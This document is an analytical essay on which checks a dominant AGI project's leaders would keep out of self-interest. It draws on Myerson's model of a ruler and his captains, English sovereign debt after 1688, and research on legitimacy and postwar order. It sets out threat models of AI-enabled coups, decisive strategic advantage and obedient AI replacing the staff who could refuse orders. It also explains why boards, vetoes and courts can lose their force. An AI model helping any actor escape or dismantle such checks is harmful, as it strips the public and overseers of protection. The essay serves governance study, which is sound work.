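# Checks that a dominant AGI project would keep out of self-interest

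## What a dominant AGI project is and when a check keeps itself in place

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A dominant AGI project is a company, a government or a coalition whose AI gives it far more power than everyone else together. No such project exists, but researchers study the possibility because powerful organisations usually keep to their limits when someone else can force them to. No one could force a dominant project, so the only limits to survive would be those its leaders preferred to keep.

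A check is any arrangement that can inform, delay, block or remove the people who run the project. An outside audit is a check, and so is a board that can dismiss a chief executive.

### How one project could pull ahead

The usual account starts with AI research, and AI companies already hand much of that work to their own systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues report figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

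AI systems that do AI research can produce better systems, which then do more of the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at this work, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. If r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would run ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. That is far from certain, because experiments need computing power and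 a big training run can take three months or more.

For dominance, the gap between first and second place matters more than the speed of progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that self-improving AI widens the leader's advantage over a rival a few months behind. If the rival follows the same path six months later and capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month lag comes to six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as capable. Ord also shows that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to reach than recent models suggest, because each round of improvement would have to take almost no time. But any growth faster than exponential is enough to widen the gap.

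A lead in capability could then become a lead in wealth and weapons. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two rival economies and finds that an early lead can compound even without an explosion in AI research. Systems in wide use generate data that improves them, and the income they earn pays for hardware that the follower cannot afford. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through.

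The end point is called a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to get what one wants against all opposition and to keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, defined it as an advantage big enough for complete world domination.

William MacAskill, also a philosopher, developed this idea in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He assumes that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can build AI that reliably does what they or its users intend. The first project to build AGI must then decide whose intentions the AI will follow. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the AI's written principles. The board would then control that AGI and every system it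 later built. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the project might automate almost the whole economy, rapidly raise an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. It would in effect be a world government. Whether to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, would be the project's decision.

MacAskill offers this as one possibility among several and calls the note work in progress. The scenario would require a fast, long intelligence explosion that happens mostly inside one organisation. He thinks a private company is the least likely to become dominant, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project avoids that constraint, though other countries can still threaten war or withhold components needed for chipmaking. A coalition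 of governments would have fewer remaining adversaries and might contain the entire chip supply chain, so the project with the most partners to restrain it from inside would also have the fewest outsiders able to restrain it.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could gain such an advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, find it "not at all clear", because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence remains a key check on even very advanced states. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large enough AI lead could let one power disarm the others. Such an advantage is also doubtful for more mundane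 reasons, because spies might make any lead brief, and scientific experiments and new supply chains take time however clever the planner. If the doubters are right, the leading project will still need other people and ordinary checks will keep working, but the case in which they are wrong is harder.

### Why outside limits would lose their force

Courts rely on other people to enforce their judgments. An injunction works because police will enter the building, banks will freeze an account and employees want to avoid prison. A regulator's fine relies on the same people, and a contract binds only about as far as a court will enforce it. These checks all work through the project's dependence on others, which is the extent to which it needs what they supply or can be harmed if they withhold it.

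A dominant project would depend little on other actors. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks "work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". The project would also depend little on its own staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that did those jobs and obeyed one person would end that reliance, so strikes and resignations would no longer give staff leverage.

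Consequences that restrain an actor today may be too small to restrain it once it is far stronger. Patell and Guest call this general difficulty the power shift problem. A fine that would hurt a company now would be trivial to the owner of an automated economy. Reputation weakens for a related reason. States keep their word partly because others will get a chance to punish them later, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage may never give them that chance. Competition also helps restrain companies, and it too would be gone. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), checks in a single centralised project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse.

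The one possible way out is for a project to bind itself beforehand, so thoroughly that changing its mind later would make no difference. For example, it might build AI that refuses to help anyone overpower other countries, whoever gives the order. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees and list obstacles to them. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, outsiders would struggle to confirm that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere, and a restricted system might help build an unrestricted successor. Unless someone solves these problems before the project becomes dominant, only the checks it wants to keep will remain.

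### Five kinds of check, from disclosure to removal

Checks differ in how much power they give over the people being checked. The weakest is disclosure, which lets someone outside the leadership see what is going on. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. With advice, the outsider also gives a judgement. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers could publish that finding but could not use it to stop a release.

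Some checks delay the project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written for a project under government leadership, calls for watertight safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use. Nobody yet knows how to write one for models much more powerful than today's, so a project that followed the paper's protocols would in effect postpone AGI until researchers learned how. A veto goes further and lets someone other than the leader refuse outright. For example, the project might need a safety committee's signature before it changes the principles its AI follows. Other checks let someone remove the leaders, as when a board can dismiss the chief executive.

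Disclosure and advice are advisory checks, because leaders are free to ignore the information or criticism they receive. Veto and removal are binding, because they take effect even if the leader objects. Delay is binding only if the leader cannot waive it, so a pause that the chief executive can cancel is advisory.

The charter is a poor guide to which side of this line a check falls on, because that depends on who prevails when the leader says no. A committee may have a veto on paper, but it has none in practice if the chief executive can replace its members overnight. Disclosure can also be misclassified. It often hurts leaders today because voters, investors or prosecutors may act on what they learn, but it loses that force when those groups lose their power over the project.

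### The test of a self-enforcing check

A check is self-enforcing when leaders keep it because they expect it to benefit them more than the freedom they would gain by dropping it. Economists call such an arrangement incentive-compatible.

They make that comparison again each time the check gets in their way. It does not depend on what they preferred when they set up the check or on what they spent. Patell and Guest make the point about spending for promises between states. What a state has already spent is the same whether it keeps or breaks the promise, so even a leader who planned to break it would be willing to spend that much. A promise is a credible commitment, one that others have grounds to believe, only if the promiser will still have reason to keep it later.

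The value of the lost freedom is whatever the leaders could gain by doing what the check prevents. Advisory checks pass the test easily because leaders can ignore advice and so lose almost nothing. Binding checks are the difficult ones, and more powerful leaders lose more to them. A veto over a world government's plans, for example, takes far more from its leaders than a veto over a small laboratory's plans takes from its director.

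A check takes away some of a leader's freedom but brings two kinds of benefit, and most of the disagreement about dominant projects is over how much each kind counts. Some benefits come from other people. Staff, investors and allied governments may support a project more willingly if it accepts limits, and the public may resist it less. Other benefits would remain even if outsiders had nothing left to give or withhold. A check can catch a leader's errors and protect the leader from rivals and successors. If S is the value of support and acceptance, P is the value of fewer errors and protection, and F is the value of the freedom lost, leaders keep the check while S + P is greater than F.

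To use invented numbers, suppose a safety committee can veto new models, and the outside trust this brings is worth 30 a year to the project's leaders. Each year there is also a 2% chance that the committee stops a blunder that would have done them 1,000 in harm, which is worth 20 on average. The leaders value the freedom they lose at 25 a year. They keep the committee today because it is worth 50 to them, more than the 25 they lose. Once the project no longer needs anyone's trust, the committee is worth only 20, and the leaders are better off without it. If the blunder would have done 2,000 in harm, however, the committee is worth 40 even without outside trust, and they keep it. The example slightly favors the committee, since the value of the lost freedom would probably grow as well.

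A game-theoretic study, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest when the expected cost of losing control of the technology exceeds the gains from supremacy. The state would bear that loss itself, so its reason for caution would not depend on anyone else's approval. Safeguards against coups can also serve a leader's own interest, because the same AI that lets a leader do without loyal officers could let a subordinate seize the leader's place. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even the most powerful people have good reason to support such safeguards while they cannot tell who would end up in power.

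Admiration doesn't fit neatly into either group of benefits, because it comes from other people but could matter even to a leader who had nothing to fear from them. Patell and Guest allow that a dominant United States might still prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. They judge this motive real but probably too weak to make a promise credible by itself.

### Whose interest, and what counts as interest

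Leaders also keep limits that fail the test. Some believe it would be wrong to rule without them, and others keep them out of habit. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly early in the Cold War to conquer the world, and a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes this to ethical, political and normative constraints. The political constraints may well have involved self-interest, but it is unlikely to explain all of the restraint.

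Here, a check serves a leader's self-interest only if it advances aims other than keeping the check itself. If a leader's belief that a veto is right counted as a benefit of having it, every check that anyone kept would pass the test. The leader's other aims need not be selfish. A leader who wants to cure diseases also has an interest in catching errors. Conviction may restrain people more than self-interest does, but it depends on particular people, who change their minds and leave office. A successor with quite different values would still want to avoid a disastrous mistake.

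Whether a check is in a project's self-interest also depends on whose interest is counted. A project has a chief executive, a board and owners, and what is good for the organisation as a whole may not suit any of them. Owners benefit from being able to remove a failing chief executive, who would rather they couldn't. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that the chief executive of a private company might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or stop listening to them once AGI arrived. The check would then be gone even though it was good for the company. Whether a check lasts therefore depends on whether the people able to dismantle it think it serves them, and AI that replaces staff tends to shrink that group, possibly to one person.

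A coalition of governments might keep the group larger. MacAskill argues that if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. So as long as no government can run the project alone, each has a selfish reason to want a veto over its partners and to put up with theirs.

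## The view that limits on leaders win them more support

Few people gain power alone. Leaders need help from soldiers, lenders, engineers and allies, and much of these supporters' reward can come only after the leader has won. By then the leader needs them less and may prefer to keep the reward. People who foresee this will hold back their help, so a leader whom nobody can judge may be too weak to win. On this view, leaders gain power by letting others judge whether they keep their promises, because this gives supporters a reason to trust them.

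### A ruler and his captains

The economist Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. He imagines an island whose ruler collects an income R each year. Challengers turn up at random, λ of them a year on average, so if λ is 0.2 the ruler can expect one every five years. Each challenge leads to a battle, and the winner rules until the next one. If the ruler brings n captains and the challenger brings m, the ruler's chance of winning is

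p = nˢ / (nˢ + mˢ)

where s measures how much an advantage in numbers counts. Equal forces have an even chance. If s is 1.5, a side with twice as many captains wins about 74% of the time.

Each battle costs a captain c in effort and danger. In return the ruler promises him a yearly income for as long as the ruler stays in power. The captain bears the cost whatever happens but collects only if his side wins, and he may have to fight again later. He also values future income less than present income, at a discount rate δ. The smallest yearly wage that makes fighting worth his while is

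y = c(δ + λ) / p

Captains therefore ask for more pay when challenges are frequent and less when they expect to win. For example, if c is 5, δ is 0.05, λ is 0.2 and the chance of winning is one half, each captain needs 2.5 a year.

Nobody outside the group can force the ruler to pay his captains, so his losses from cheating one depend on what the captains can learn from one another. Myerson calls a ruler absolute if each captain deals only with him. A captain he has cheated won't fight for him again, but the others never hear of it. Between battles, such a ruler is tempted to stop paying some of his captains, since he saves their wages at once and only somewhat worsens his odds in a battle that may be years away. The captains know this, so they will believe his promise to maintain a force only if it is small enough that he would want to keep all of it in peacetime.

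Myerson proves that an absolute ruler would always do better if he could commit to more captains than that. A larger force wins more often and costs less per captain, because captains who are more likely to win will accept a lower wage. But the ruler can't make that commitment, because nobody believes he would keep the larger force once he was safe.

The ruler can solve the problem by bringing his captains together. Princes have long kept courts where their main supporters met regularly, and at such a court the others can take even an unexpected absence as a sign that something is wrong. If the ruler cheats one captain, they all desert him, and he faces the next challenger alone and loses. The captains have reason to complain honestly. A captain in good standing profits from the ruler's survival and would only hurt himself with a false accusation. Once the ruler has cheated him, he has nothing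 left to lose by complaining.

This is a weak court, because it can only wait for a challenger. A strong court can bring the ruler down itself as soon as it loses confidence in him. Myerson also shows that competition can make a strong court necessary. If every contender can negotiate the size of his following before the fight, each wants a large one, and the forces grow until nobody gains by recruiting more. Unless the size of a force has very little effect on who wins, a leader with a weak court or no court can't recruit anyone against rivals that large. In an example with an income of 90 and s at 1.5, contenders settle at 30 captains each. A leader with no court can't credibly raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court can't above about 16. A leader with a strong court can match the 30, although their wages take 75 of his 90.

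The leader therefore keeps only a sixth of the income, and his own supporters can remove him. But his alternative is to win nothing. In terms of S, P and F, he gains more from the support a check brings than he loses in freedom, so he keeps the check out of self-interest.

An obvious objection is that some tyrants turned on their own supporters. Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, and suggests that an established tyrant can survive by spreading so much suspicion that his courtiers never dare to act together. He regards such cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged the leader they were helping, and notes that the Soviet party elite gained secure privileges after Stalin died. That answer is reasonable for a theory of what usually happens, but it is less reassuring if a single misjudgement could be permanent.

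The court also may not protect everyone. If supporters treat a breach of the constitution as a sign that the leader would cheat them too, their threat to desert also enforces the constitution. But Myerson points out that a leader might cheat people whom the supporters regard as outsiders without losing the supporters' trust. A project could therefore keep every promise to its investors and still treat everyone else as it liked.

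### When challengers stop coming

A ruler with a weak court keeps his promise if ruling with his captains is worth at least as much as cheating them all and enjoying the whole income until the next challenger arrives. In symbols,

(R − ny) / (δ + λ − λp) ≥ R / (δ + λ)

The left side is the income left after wages, adjusted for discounting and for the risk of losing a battle. On the right the ruler pays no wages but is sure to lose the next battle. Putting in the minimum wage and rearranging gives

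λp²R ≥ nc(δ + λ)²

As λ falls towards zero, the left side of the inequality also falls to zero, but the right side falls only to ncδ². The promise therefore fails if challengers become rare enough, however large the income. The inequality is equivalent to a limit on n that Myerson proves, and he observes that this limit becomes small when challenges are rare. The worked example that follows and its application to an AI project are derived from his model, but he makes neither claim himself.

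Suppose R is 100, c is 5, each side has ten captains and an even chance of winning, and the discount rate is 0.05. The condition then holds only if λ is between about 0.006 and 0.39, or from roughly one challenge every 157 years to one every two and a half years.

| Average time between challenges | Yearly pay of all ten captains | Value to the ruler of keeping the promise | Value to the ruler of breaking it |
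|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 55 | 150 | 182 |
| 20 years | 10 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 200 years | 5.5 | 1,800 | 1,818 |
| No further challenges | 5 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

When challenges come every two years, captains fight so often that their wages exceed the value of their loyalty. When challenges come every 200 years, loyalty costs little, but the ruler hardly needs it. The difference between the last two columns is the value of a good name to the ruler, minus the cost of maintaining it. That value is 200, or two years' income, with a challenge every 20 years, but it falls to minus 100 when no challenges are left, so he would then be better off without a good name.

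The lower limit is surprisingly favorable to the view that limits bring support, because even a ruler who expects only one serious challenge in a century keeps his word. However, this result assumes that a ruler without captains always loses, which suits medieval princes better than AI projects. A project with automated laboratories and weapons might win alone. Suppose that challenges come every 20 years and that captains would still raise the ruler's chance of winning to one half. If his chance without them were more than one in three, he would do better to cheat. So he may break his promise well before the last challenger is gone.

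The argument can also fail if a leader's supporters are easy to replace. In Myerson's model, the supporters at court need some control over recruitment, because a ruler who could always find new supporters would have no reason to pay the old ones for past service. AI that can do the work of engineers, officers and officials would give a leader as many replacements as they wanted.

A ruler who cheats a strong court, by contrast, falls at once, so he keeps his promise as long as the wages come to less than his income. In the example with no further challenges, they come to only 5 out of 100, which easily meets this condition. His incentive doesn't weaken as outside challengers disappear, because the threat comes from the court itself. But the court's power to depose him is an assumption of the model. A ruler who could safely abolish the court would no longer have this reason to keep his promise,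 so the argument depends on whether the court's members could still remove him after he had become dominant.

### What lenders gave the English Crown

The best-known historical case for this view is English public borrowing after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William III replaced James II and Parliament gained new powers over the Crown. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how earlier kings mistreated their lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 the Crown partly repudiated a debt of more than a million pounds.

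After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament represented wealthy people, who had an interest in being repaid. From 1694 government loans also went through the Bank of England, which belonged to the lenders and would have had to stop payment if the government stopped paying interest. According to North and Weingast, the king accepted these limits because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove him and because, in exchange for its larger say, it gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

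The Crown could then borrow more than any Stuart king had managed. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £78 million in 1750. By 1697 it had grown from 2 or 3% of national output to roughly 40%. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. The king could no longer cheat his lenders, and their money let him fight a war that his predecessors could not have paid for.

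North and Weingast explain why a king's wish to borrow again often wasn't enough to make him repay. A king fighting for survival cares little about his credit ten years later, so he is most likely to default in a major war, when he most needs lenders to trust him. Kings also turned on their creditors when they found better ones, because the old lenders' threat to stop lending no longer deterred them. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances.

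Historians have since challenged the English story, mainly over when interest rates fell and why. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) find that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. If investors had seen the new constitution as a firm guarantee, rates should have fallen sooner.

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, adds that interest rates on government debt didn't fall steadily. They rose again after 1710, when the Tory party won a landslide in the House of Commons, and dropped after the rival Whigs took control in 1715. Between July and early November 1710, the price of Bank of England shares fell by 20%. The constitution had not changed, but different people now held the vetoes. Most members of both parties owned land and might have gained from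 a default, since taxes on land helped to service the debt. The Whigs still protected lenders, because financiers belonged to their coalition and backed them on religion, foreign policy and the succession. Stasavage estimates that rates were about two percentage points lower under full Whig control than under full Tory control, though he had few loans to compare. A veto therefore reassures supporters only if its holder wants what they want. Stasavage also cites a French proposal of 1715 to limit the king's power in order to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

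*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) argues that 1688 was a turning point, but that interest rates are the wrong evidence for it. A higher rate makes default more tempting, so lenders who distrust a king mostly lend him less and for shorter periods. Both changed clearly after 1688. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, and by 1715 it had £29.6 million. War increased the demand for loans, but it doesn't explain all of the growth. In 1699 and 1700, with the war over, Parliament authorised loans worth 46% of the Crown's yearly income, compared with about 5% under James II.

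The amounts lent are the stronger evidence, and they favor the view that limits bring support. But Cox gives a different reason for the change, and the reason matters more here than the date. He doubts that the threat of deposing the king had much to do with it, and argues that Parliament controlled William by granting him taxes for short periods only. The revenue Parliament could cut off, discounted for the wait before it could do so, came to about 7% of the Crown's yearly income under James II and 69% under William and Mary. If Cox is right, the Crown kept its word largely because it would soon need more money, and not because it faced something like a strong court, as North and Weingast's account implies. A king with a large income of his own would then have been much harder to hold to his promises.

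### Which institutions bind an autocrat

Many autocrats have a constitution, a ruling party and a legislature, and still do as they please. The political scientist Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain such leaders only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, making them potential challengers. For example, a rival who becomes defence minister gains contacts and perhaps the loyalty of officers, and can use them if the leader breaks the bargain, whereas a seat in a powerless assembly provides no such leverage.

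Leaders accept real constraints when they come to power weak and others could depose them. In Meng's model, this holds even for a leader who will probably be much stronger later, because he has to survive the first period to benefit from later ones. His bargain then changes how power is divided. As the view predicts, Meng's study of 46 African countries from 1960 to 2010 finds that initially weak leaders who accepted constraints faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer.

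Her findings are much less encouraging about leaders who start out strong. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, a review of her book, Wescott (2021) summarises her as finding that leaders who are strong relative to other elites when they take power can rule by personal instinct. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) likewise argue that a ruler has not truly shared power unless others have gained enough of it to make breaking the deal costly. A promise to consult people is therefore worth little if they can do nothing when the ruler stops consulting them.

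Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, asks how a legislature could constrain a ruler who can bribe its members or use force against them. If the ruler needs nearly every vote, he has to bribe many people, but a handful of opponents can block him, and he can easily repress so few people. If he needs only a few votes, bribery is cheap. The constitution constrains him only if the voting rule is between these extremes and the legislature is large. Giving one independent board member a veto may therefore not be enough to constrain an AGI project, since the project may need to bribe or coerce only that person.

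The result depends on the assumption that repression stops being worthwhile for a ruler once there are enough opponents. Bandeira sets aside the "uninteresting case" of a ruler who always finds it worthwhile. A dominant project with AI soldiers and police might be such a ruler, and adding legislators would then do little to protect the constitution.

### What an AI project could promise

A project trying to be the first to build AGI needs money, chips, electricity, skilled people and the goodwill of governments. Employees draw salaries and investors may be able to sell shares long before AGI arrives, so neither group has to rely entirely on what the leaders do later. To that extent, the project needs less trust than Myerson's ruler, whose captains collect nothing until he has won. Trust matters most for commitments the project can keep only after it succeeds, such as promises to share the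 income of an automated economy, to give supporters a say in how the AGI is used, or never to let it help overpower an ally.

A project might ask five governments to supply it with chips and withhold them from its rivals, in return for a say in what its AGI may do. If it signs a separate secret agreement with each government, it can later break its agreement with the weakest, and the others may not find out. The governments will expect this and offer less. The project could make itself more valuable to them by setting up a joint council, letting all five see how it treats each one, and accepting that a breach with one would end its dealings with all. Although the council would be weak as a court, it would bring in more partners on better terms while the project still needed them, so the leaders would have a selfish reason to create it.

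Officials have already met a mild form of this problem in the chip industry. *The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026) describes how the office that distributed American semiconductor manufacturing subsidies under the CHIPS programme offered contracts that it would administer at "the discretion of the government". Some applicants were uneasy and wanted courts to hold the government to the stricter standard of reasonableness that is usual in commercial agreements. The office's lawyers concluded that it had no authority to agree to this. Mechanick concludes from the case that a government can be weaker because it cannot bind itself. We can't tell from this case how many good projects were lost or what better terms would have saved. Still, a government AI project would probably have to deal with some of the same companies, with much higher stakes.

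All of these bargains lose their value as the project needs less from others. A council that can only withhold chips has no power over a project that makes its own. Edward I still wanted credit when he turned on his old creditors, but he had another source for it. A dominant project would have other sources for nearly everything it needs.

Partners who expect this should ask for a strong court while they can still get it. They might also demand joint control over some of the data centres, or a rule that nobody can change the AI's basic instructions without their keys. These powers would have to work even against a project that no longer wanted anything from the partners, which is a severe engineering requirement as well as a political one. Meng's work suggests that a project would agree to such terms only if it was weak enough to need its partners badly, perhaps because several projects were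 close together and none could win alone. A project that was already well ahead would have less reason to sign, and one that a powerful government ran from the start might never go through a weak period.

The partners must also take the possibility of dominance seriously. An investor who thinks of the project as an ordinary technology company will ask for ordinary shareholder rights, which a dominant project could ignore. Myerson himself attributes tyranny to early supporters misjudging a leader, and they seem especially likely to do so when the leader could gain a kind of power that has never existed before.

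Myerson finds that a group that shares power equally prefers to stay smaller than a single leader's following, because each new member takes a full share instead of a captain's minimum wage. In his example, such groups settle at 18 members, compared with 30 captains under a single leader. If challenges come less than once every 20 years and the other figures stay the same, the equilibrium size falls to zero, because each group always wants to be smaller than its rivals. He models recruitment, not expulsion, but governments that had won together would have a similar reason to want fewer partners. Mutual vetoes could stop them from removing partners only while each member could still defend its place.

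After a project became dominant, a good reputation would still have some value wherever the project needed people's willing help. If it feared that a new rival might appear, or relied on one foreign supplier for a part it could not make, it would have reason to keep its promises to whoever could help. A reputation for restraint among other states, and acceptance by the general public, might bring other benefits. But as a way of recruiting supporters, a reputation is worth only as much as the help it can still attract, and a project that could do without helpers would save money by no longer maintaining it.

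## The view that accepted power costs less than forced power

Even if a dominant project needed no more supporters, other people could ignore its rules, sabotage its equipment or help its remaining enemies. The project could watch and punish them, but this would take fewer resources if people saw its power as legitimate, meaning that they believed it had a right to be obeyed. On this view, the project would follow fair procedures, consult the people it affects and share its wealth in order to gain that legitimacy.

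### Why taxpayers pay

No government can afford to audit everyone, so tax systems rely on most people paying without being audited. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance. The law requires people to pay, but many do so because they have confidence in the government and feel an obligation to it. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) argues that people who consider a government neither trustworthy nor legitimate obey only under coercion, while those who trust it obey if they believe it will make free-riders obey too. Those who also think it legitimate, she argues, obey without coercion or assurance that others will.

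Levi calls a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, makes and enforces decisions fairly, and delivers services. To be legitimate, it also needs people to accept the reasons given for who holds power and how they use it. A government that is trusted but not legitimate must still spend something on enforcement. Willing taxpayers don't want to be the only ones paying, so it has to catch some evaders to keep them willing.

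Levi's work on military service shows that a government can lose much of one group's cooperation while keeping another's. In both world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers and French speakers resisted. French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises about bilingual education. They also believed the government could consider conscription only if another country invaded Canada.

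China is a harder case, because its government had far more force than its taxpayers. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) reports that officials recorded 14,176 incidents of tax resistance between 1987 and 1991, including thousands of assaults on tax collectors. The central government sent armed police to arrest the leaders of one rebellion. But it also let villagers sue officials who beat them or tore down their homes, and hundreds of thousands of rural people have done so. In 2000 the government approved replacing illegal local fees with formal taxes. The Communist Party kept its power throughout, since the lawsuits challenged local officials and not the party's right to rule.

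### What happens when the police are fair

The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case that fair treatment produces willing obedience. For his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. According to Hamilton's review of the book, *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), Tyler found that people's morals and their sense that the law was legitimate influenced them more than self-interest did. Legitimacy depended heavily on fair procedures, and people judged fairness largely by things other than the result, such as whether they got to have their say. This would be very useful to a ruler, who can hear everyone out even when some of them won't get the decision they want.

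The second round of interviews let Tyler trace how people's views changed after they dealt with the police or the courts. However, only 291 people in that round had had an encounter in which something was at stake. Hamilton warned that other causal explanations might fit the data equally well, and suspected that the findings might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies. A government may not gain much time by letting people complain about food shortages.

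Levi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in poorer countries, using a 2005 survey of more than 23,000 people across Africa. Interviewers asked whether the tax department, the courts and the police always had the right to make people obey. People with the best view of their government's fairness were about 8 percentage points more likely to say yes than those with the worst. For competence, meaning honest officials and reliable enforcement, the difference was about 17 points. The survey did not measure whether people paid their taxes, and people who already accept a government may judge it more kindly.

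The larger figure for competence is some evidence against the view that acceptance requires limits. An AI-run administration might be honest and efficient without giving anyone a say in what it did. But competence in this survey included enforcing the law against a top official, which is a real limit on the powerful. People who believed the government would do this were more likely to accept its authority.

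Experiments can test more directly whether fair treatment causes acceptance. The first large trial covered more than 20,000 stops for roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia, where the police normally spent about 30 seconds on each driver. Some officers instead followed a script in which they greeted the driver, explained the test, invited questions, handed over a newsletter and said thank you. These drivers reported more respect for the police and more willingness to obey them.

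MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat this in Scotland. They gave a randomly chosen half of the country's 20 road policing units a checklist of messages and a leaflet for drivers. Among drivers stopped by these units, satisfaction and trust in the officers fell relative to drivers stopped by the other units. Their view of the police in general didn't change. Scottish officers already explained themselves and chatted to drivers, so the checklist added less than the Queensland script had.

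A larger intervention had better results. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) assigned half of 120 high-crime streets in three American cities to officers with 40 hours of training in fair treatment. Those officers made over 60% fewer arrests than a comparison group. Recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower in relative terms during the experiment, although calls from the public did not fall significantly. Residents were also less likely to think that the police harassed people, but they did not consider the police any more legitimate, contrary to what Tyler's theory predicts. The trained officers did only about half of the policing on these streets, which may have hidden an effect. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, a follow-up to their sceptical 2017 essay, Nagin and Telep still found no good evidence that fairer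 treatment causes people to obey the law.

The American trial is more encouraging for a cost-conscious ruler than it looks, because fewer arrests and less crime save money whether or not anyone's beliefs have changed. However, the savings came from how officers behaved on the street, and a leader can order subordinates to be polite without accepting any limit on what the leader may do.

Fair procedures may also do little to make people accept a rule they think is wrong. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports an experiment with 272 people who had criminal records, which varied how fair the police were and whether participants approved of the punished act. Approval had a large effect, and participants thought the police less legitimate for punishing an act they considered acceptable. If a dominant project banned a major religion, for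 example, it could not expect believers to accept the ban just because it had listened to them first.

### Why a victorious state might bind itself

A state that has just won a major war faces a similar choice about other countries. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, describes its new strength as a windfall. The state can use it to dominate the others, go home and leave them to their disputes, or build an order that they are willing to join. To build that order, it first has to overcome their fear that it will dominate or abandon them. It does this by joining institutions that restrict how it may use its power, and in return the others accept rules that suit it.

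Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winner can't use one victory to rule for ever. Weaker states likewise have less reason to resist a leading state if institutions limit what it can take from them. The leading state gives up some of what it could seize immediately, but gains rules that may still favour it after its lead shrinks.

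The main example is the United States after 1945, when the other great powers were in ruins or exhausted. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending, the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry argues that these arrangements reassured weaker countries and held them in an order centred on the United States. The arrangements also outlasted the Soviet Union. Western Europe and Japan did not begin competing with the United States for power once their common enemy had gone, though many scholars had expected them to.

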